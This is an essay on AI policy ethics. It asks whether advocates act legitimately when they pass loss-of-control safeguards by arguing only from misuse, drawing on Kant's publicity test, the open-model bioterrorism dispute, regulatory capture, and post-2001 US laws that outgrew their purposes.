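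The best-known philosophical defence of concealment itself comes from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian. He argued that an action can sometimes be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it may be best to keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. An advocate who believes that humanity's survival is at stake might be drawn to this argument, but she would have to assume that she knows better than the people she is deceiving. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the encyclopedia, answers that leaders are few and the wise are few, but "it hardly follows that the leaders are wise".

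### How the four cases fare

The objection has no force when advocates openly argue from both misuse and loss of control. It has some force when they talk mostly about misuse, because busy legislators rely on speeches and summaries. But the text of the rules still gives fair notice that they cover loss of control, and every campaigner chooses what to emphasise.

The silent case is harder, partly because the result of Kant's test depends on how generally one states the principle. "Offer each listener whichever sound argument she is likely to accept" would still work if made public, but "Don't mention loss of control, because she would vote no" would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that failing the test doesn't prove a plan is unjust. A police raid on the mafia may be proper even though announcing its date would let the targets escape.

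To tell these cases apart, Luban suggests that the fact that publicity would defeat a plan counts against it only if people's resistance rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafia's resistance does not. A senator who votes no because he has studied the evidence on loss of control and found it thin has a decent ground, and a better one than a senator who votes no because the subject reminds him of a film. But the advocate would be deciding which kind of senator she was dealing with, and she is hardly neutral.

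The question is easier to answer for each provision separately, by asking whether misuse alone would justify it. Misuse plainly justifies a duty to secure model weights, so a sponsor who mentions only spies and thieves deprives nobody of a real choice. Misuse probably also justifies most of a shutdown power. It doesn't justify a limit on automated AI research, which is mainly a safeguard against loss of control. A sponsor who passed that limit by talking only about terrorists would be misleading people, even without telling a lie.

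Campaigners can also simply be open about their own reasons. Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't share, provided they say so openly. A campaigner can tell a senator, "I worry about escaped models more than you do, but you should want this bill because of terrorists." She loses little by saying this, and the senator can ask about her worry about escaped models.

None of these defences covers a sponsor who hides her reasons. People with different reasons haven't reached an agreement if one of them has hidden hers, and the text being public is a poor excuse for misdescribing it.

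### The dispute over open models and bioterrorism

Critics have called misuse a pretext before. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked the evidence on biological weapons behind *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn asked whether language models gave people information they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and whether lack of information was what stopped people from making these weapons.

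The cited papers didn't show either. In the experiment other papers cited most often, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but no comparison group tried the same thing with a search engine. Anthropic had published alarming conclusions without the data behind them. 1a3orn traced much of the funding to one charity, Open Philanthropy, and suggested that either honest researchers had overlooked the missing comparison or the charity had obtained the citations it wanted to support a policy it already favoured.

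Some of the people 1a3orn criticised partly agreed in the replies to *Propaganda or Science*. An author of a second pandemic study accepted that some of the criticisms were justified, and an employee of SecureBio, the group behind that study, agreed that the papers didn't show current models increasing the risk. But the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to release, and its warnings were about later ones. A commenter who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project the charity had asked it to take on. Another noted that the charity had also funded the institute of a researcher whose work 1a3orn cited in support of the opposite view.

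The SecureBio employee also said that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That is plausible, and it makes their claims very hard to check. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay critics to examine its work.

1a3orn was right about the missing comparison groups. The charge of pretext is much weaker, and the critique gave no evidence that anyone was hiding a worry about loss of control. Researchers have since run controlled trials, including the one with 153 beginners, which was inconclusive. The debate is also no longer just about chatbots. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher Richard Moulange expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which will run specialised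 design tools for them.

The dispute does show one danger of arguing from misuse when the real concern is loss of control. A campaigner who does this would want the rule anyway, so she has little reason to notice weaknesses in the evidence on bioweapons, though her opponents will.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse AI companies of frightening people to shape the rules. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never let a new major airline into the market in 40 years. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving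 the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Former employees have given up shares worth large sums to issue warnings. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

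This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that the companies' proposals are good, since a sincere company can still draft a rule that suits it. Sincerity also doesn't settle Kant's test, which applies to the principle of an action and not to the motives of the person acting. Better evidence of capture is in the text of the proposals, specifically who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether a new company could afford to comply.

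Anthropic's draft bill named both risks, but Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, still accused the company of trying to write its own laws and called the bill "a bad joke". Part of the problem was that the public learned of the bill's terms only through a leak. According to the statement Mowshowitz quoted, the company had openly advocated the underlying ideas for months, so it wasn't hiding its purpose. But keeping the draft private did prevent outsiders from checking the details.

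The same statement said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like in law. That is not deceitful in itself. Suhas Subramanyam likewise publicly called FRONTIER "only the first step" when he co-sponsored it. Legislators who know that a sponsor wants more can take that into account when deciding whether to pass the bill.

### When a power outgrows its occasion

A law can end up applying well beyond its stated purpose even if its drafters were honest. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the President to use force against those who had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, and against anyone who had harboured them. Only one member voted against it. The White House had asked for a power to pre-empt future terrorism in general, but Congress had refused.

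Successive presidents nevertheless applied the authorisation to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that doesn't appear in it. They used it against al-Shabaab in Somalia and, from 2014, against the Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned. By 2016 the Congressional Research Service had found that presidents had cited it for action in 14 countries. Congress kept paying for the operations, and the government treated this as approval. But most members never had to vote on whether the authorisation should extend that far.

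This weakens the argument that the public text settles what people agreed to. The text was short and tied to one event, yet it was still interpreted broadly. An AI agency would probably have less room to do the same, because companies can sue and courts have become less willing to read statutes broadly. But companies could sue only if they knew the agency was using the power, and secret orders about unreleased models could be hard for anyone else to challenge.

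The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is closer to the silent case. Supporters argued for it as a law against terrorism, but section 213, which lets investigators search a home and tell the occupant later, applies to any federal crime. Of the 11,129 requests investigators made under this power in fiscal year 2013, only 51 concerned terrorism, while 9,401 concerned drugs. This was lawful and foreseeable from the text, but a voter who had heard only about terrorists could fairly feel misled.

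### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to name both risks in the bill's findings, the opening passage where Congress explains why it is acting. California did this in SB 53. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no findings between its title and its definitions. A few sentences of findings would help members understand why a bill about dangerous weapons also covers a company's internal use of its own model, and would help the agency in court.

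A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, addresses drift. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act had one. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using that section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later the section was about to expire, so Congress had to vote on it, and it ended the bulk collection. Section 213 of the same act had no sunset clause, so Congress never had to reconsider it.

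But a sunset clause could end protections against loss of control just as models become more dangerous. Section 215 lapsed in 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree, and an AI law could lapse the same way. Congress could put expiry dates on only the strongest powers, such as the power to restrict internal use, and make incident reporting and security requirements for model weights permanent.

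FRONTIER has expiry dates for each emergency order but none for the Act itself. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress twice a year on the use of the emergency power, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's summary. Reports are useful, but Congress received reports about the wars it had authorised in 2001 and mostly did nothing. It would be safer for the power to lapse if Congress did nothing. If officials wanted to use the law against a danger that the findings didn't mention, they could act at once, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days and stop after 180 days unless it passed a law approving the use. The Act would have to require this approval rather than let one chamber veto the use, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote.

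In 2023, supporters of regulation were describing their proposals as temporary. 1a3orn doubted this and expected limits on computing power to tighten over time, but wrote that a credible promise to raise them would ease the worry. FRONTIER's compute threshold, which officials can only raise, partly addresses this worry, but Congress might do better to allow changes in both directions, with a vote on any reduction.

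### How much of the problem remains

Passing loss-of-control rules by arguing from misuse is much less legitimate than it was a year ago. The summer's break-ins gave sponsors a public reason to talk about loss of control, and many now do. A campaigner who hid the subject today would be hiding something that 20 organisations have raised in a letter to the Senate.

Neutral wording is still common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", which may or may not include an escaped model. The ambiguity is a small fault, since reporters and other senators now know to ask about it.

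If the Senate negotiators' bill gives the government power over internal models while its sponsors keep talking about biological and nuclear weapons, members should ask which provisions those weapons justify. Supporters of limits on automated research should also say openly how far they want to go. Someone who favours a permanent ban on superintelligence can honestly support a modest oversight rule, as long as she doesn't tell legislators that she wants nothing more.

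Now that people fear loss of control, that fear can also be used as a pretext for other aims. Some AI leaders want companies to coordinate on slowing development, which may require an exemption from competition law. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) expresses the suspicion this raises: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The companies could respond by requesting an exemption that covers only safety measures, bars discussion of prices and customers, and lets competition officials attend the meetings.
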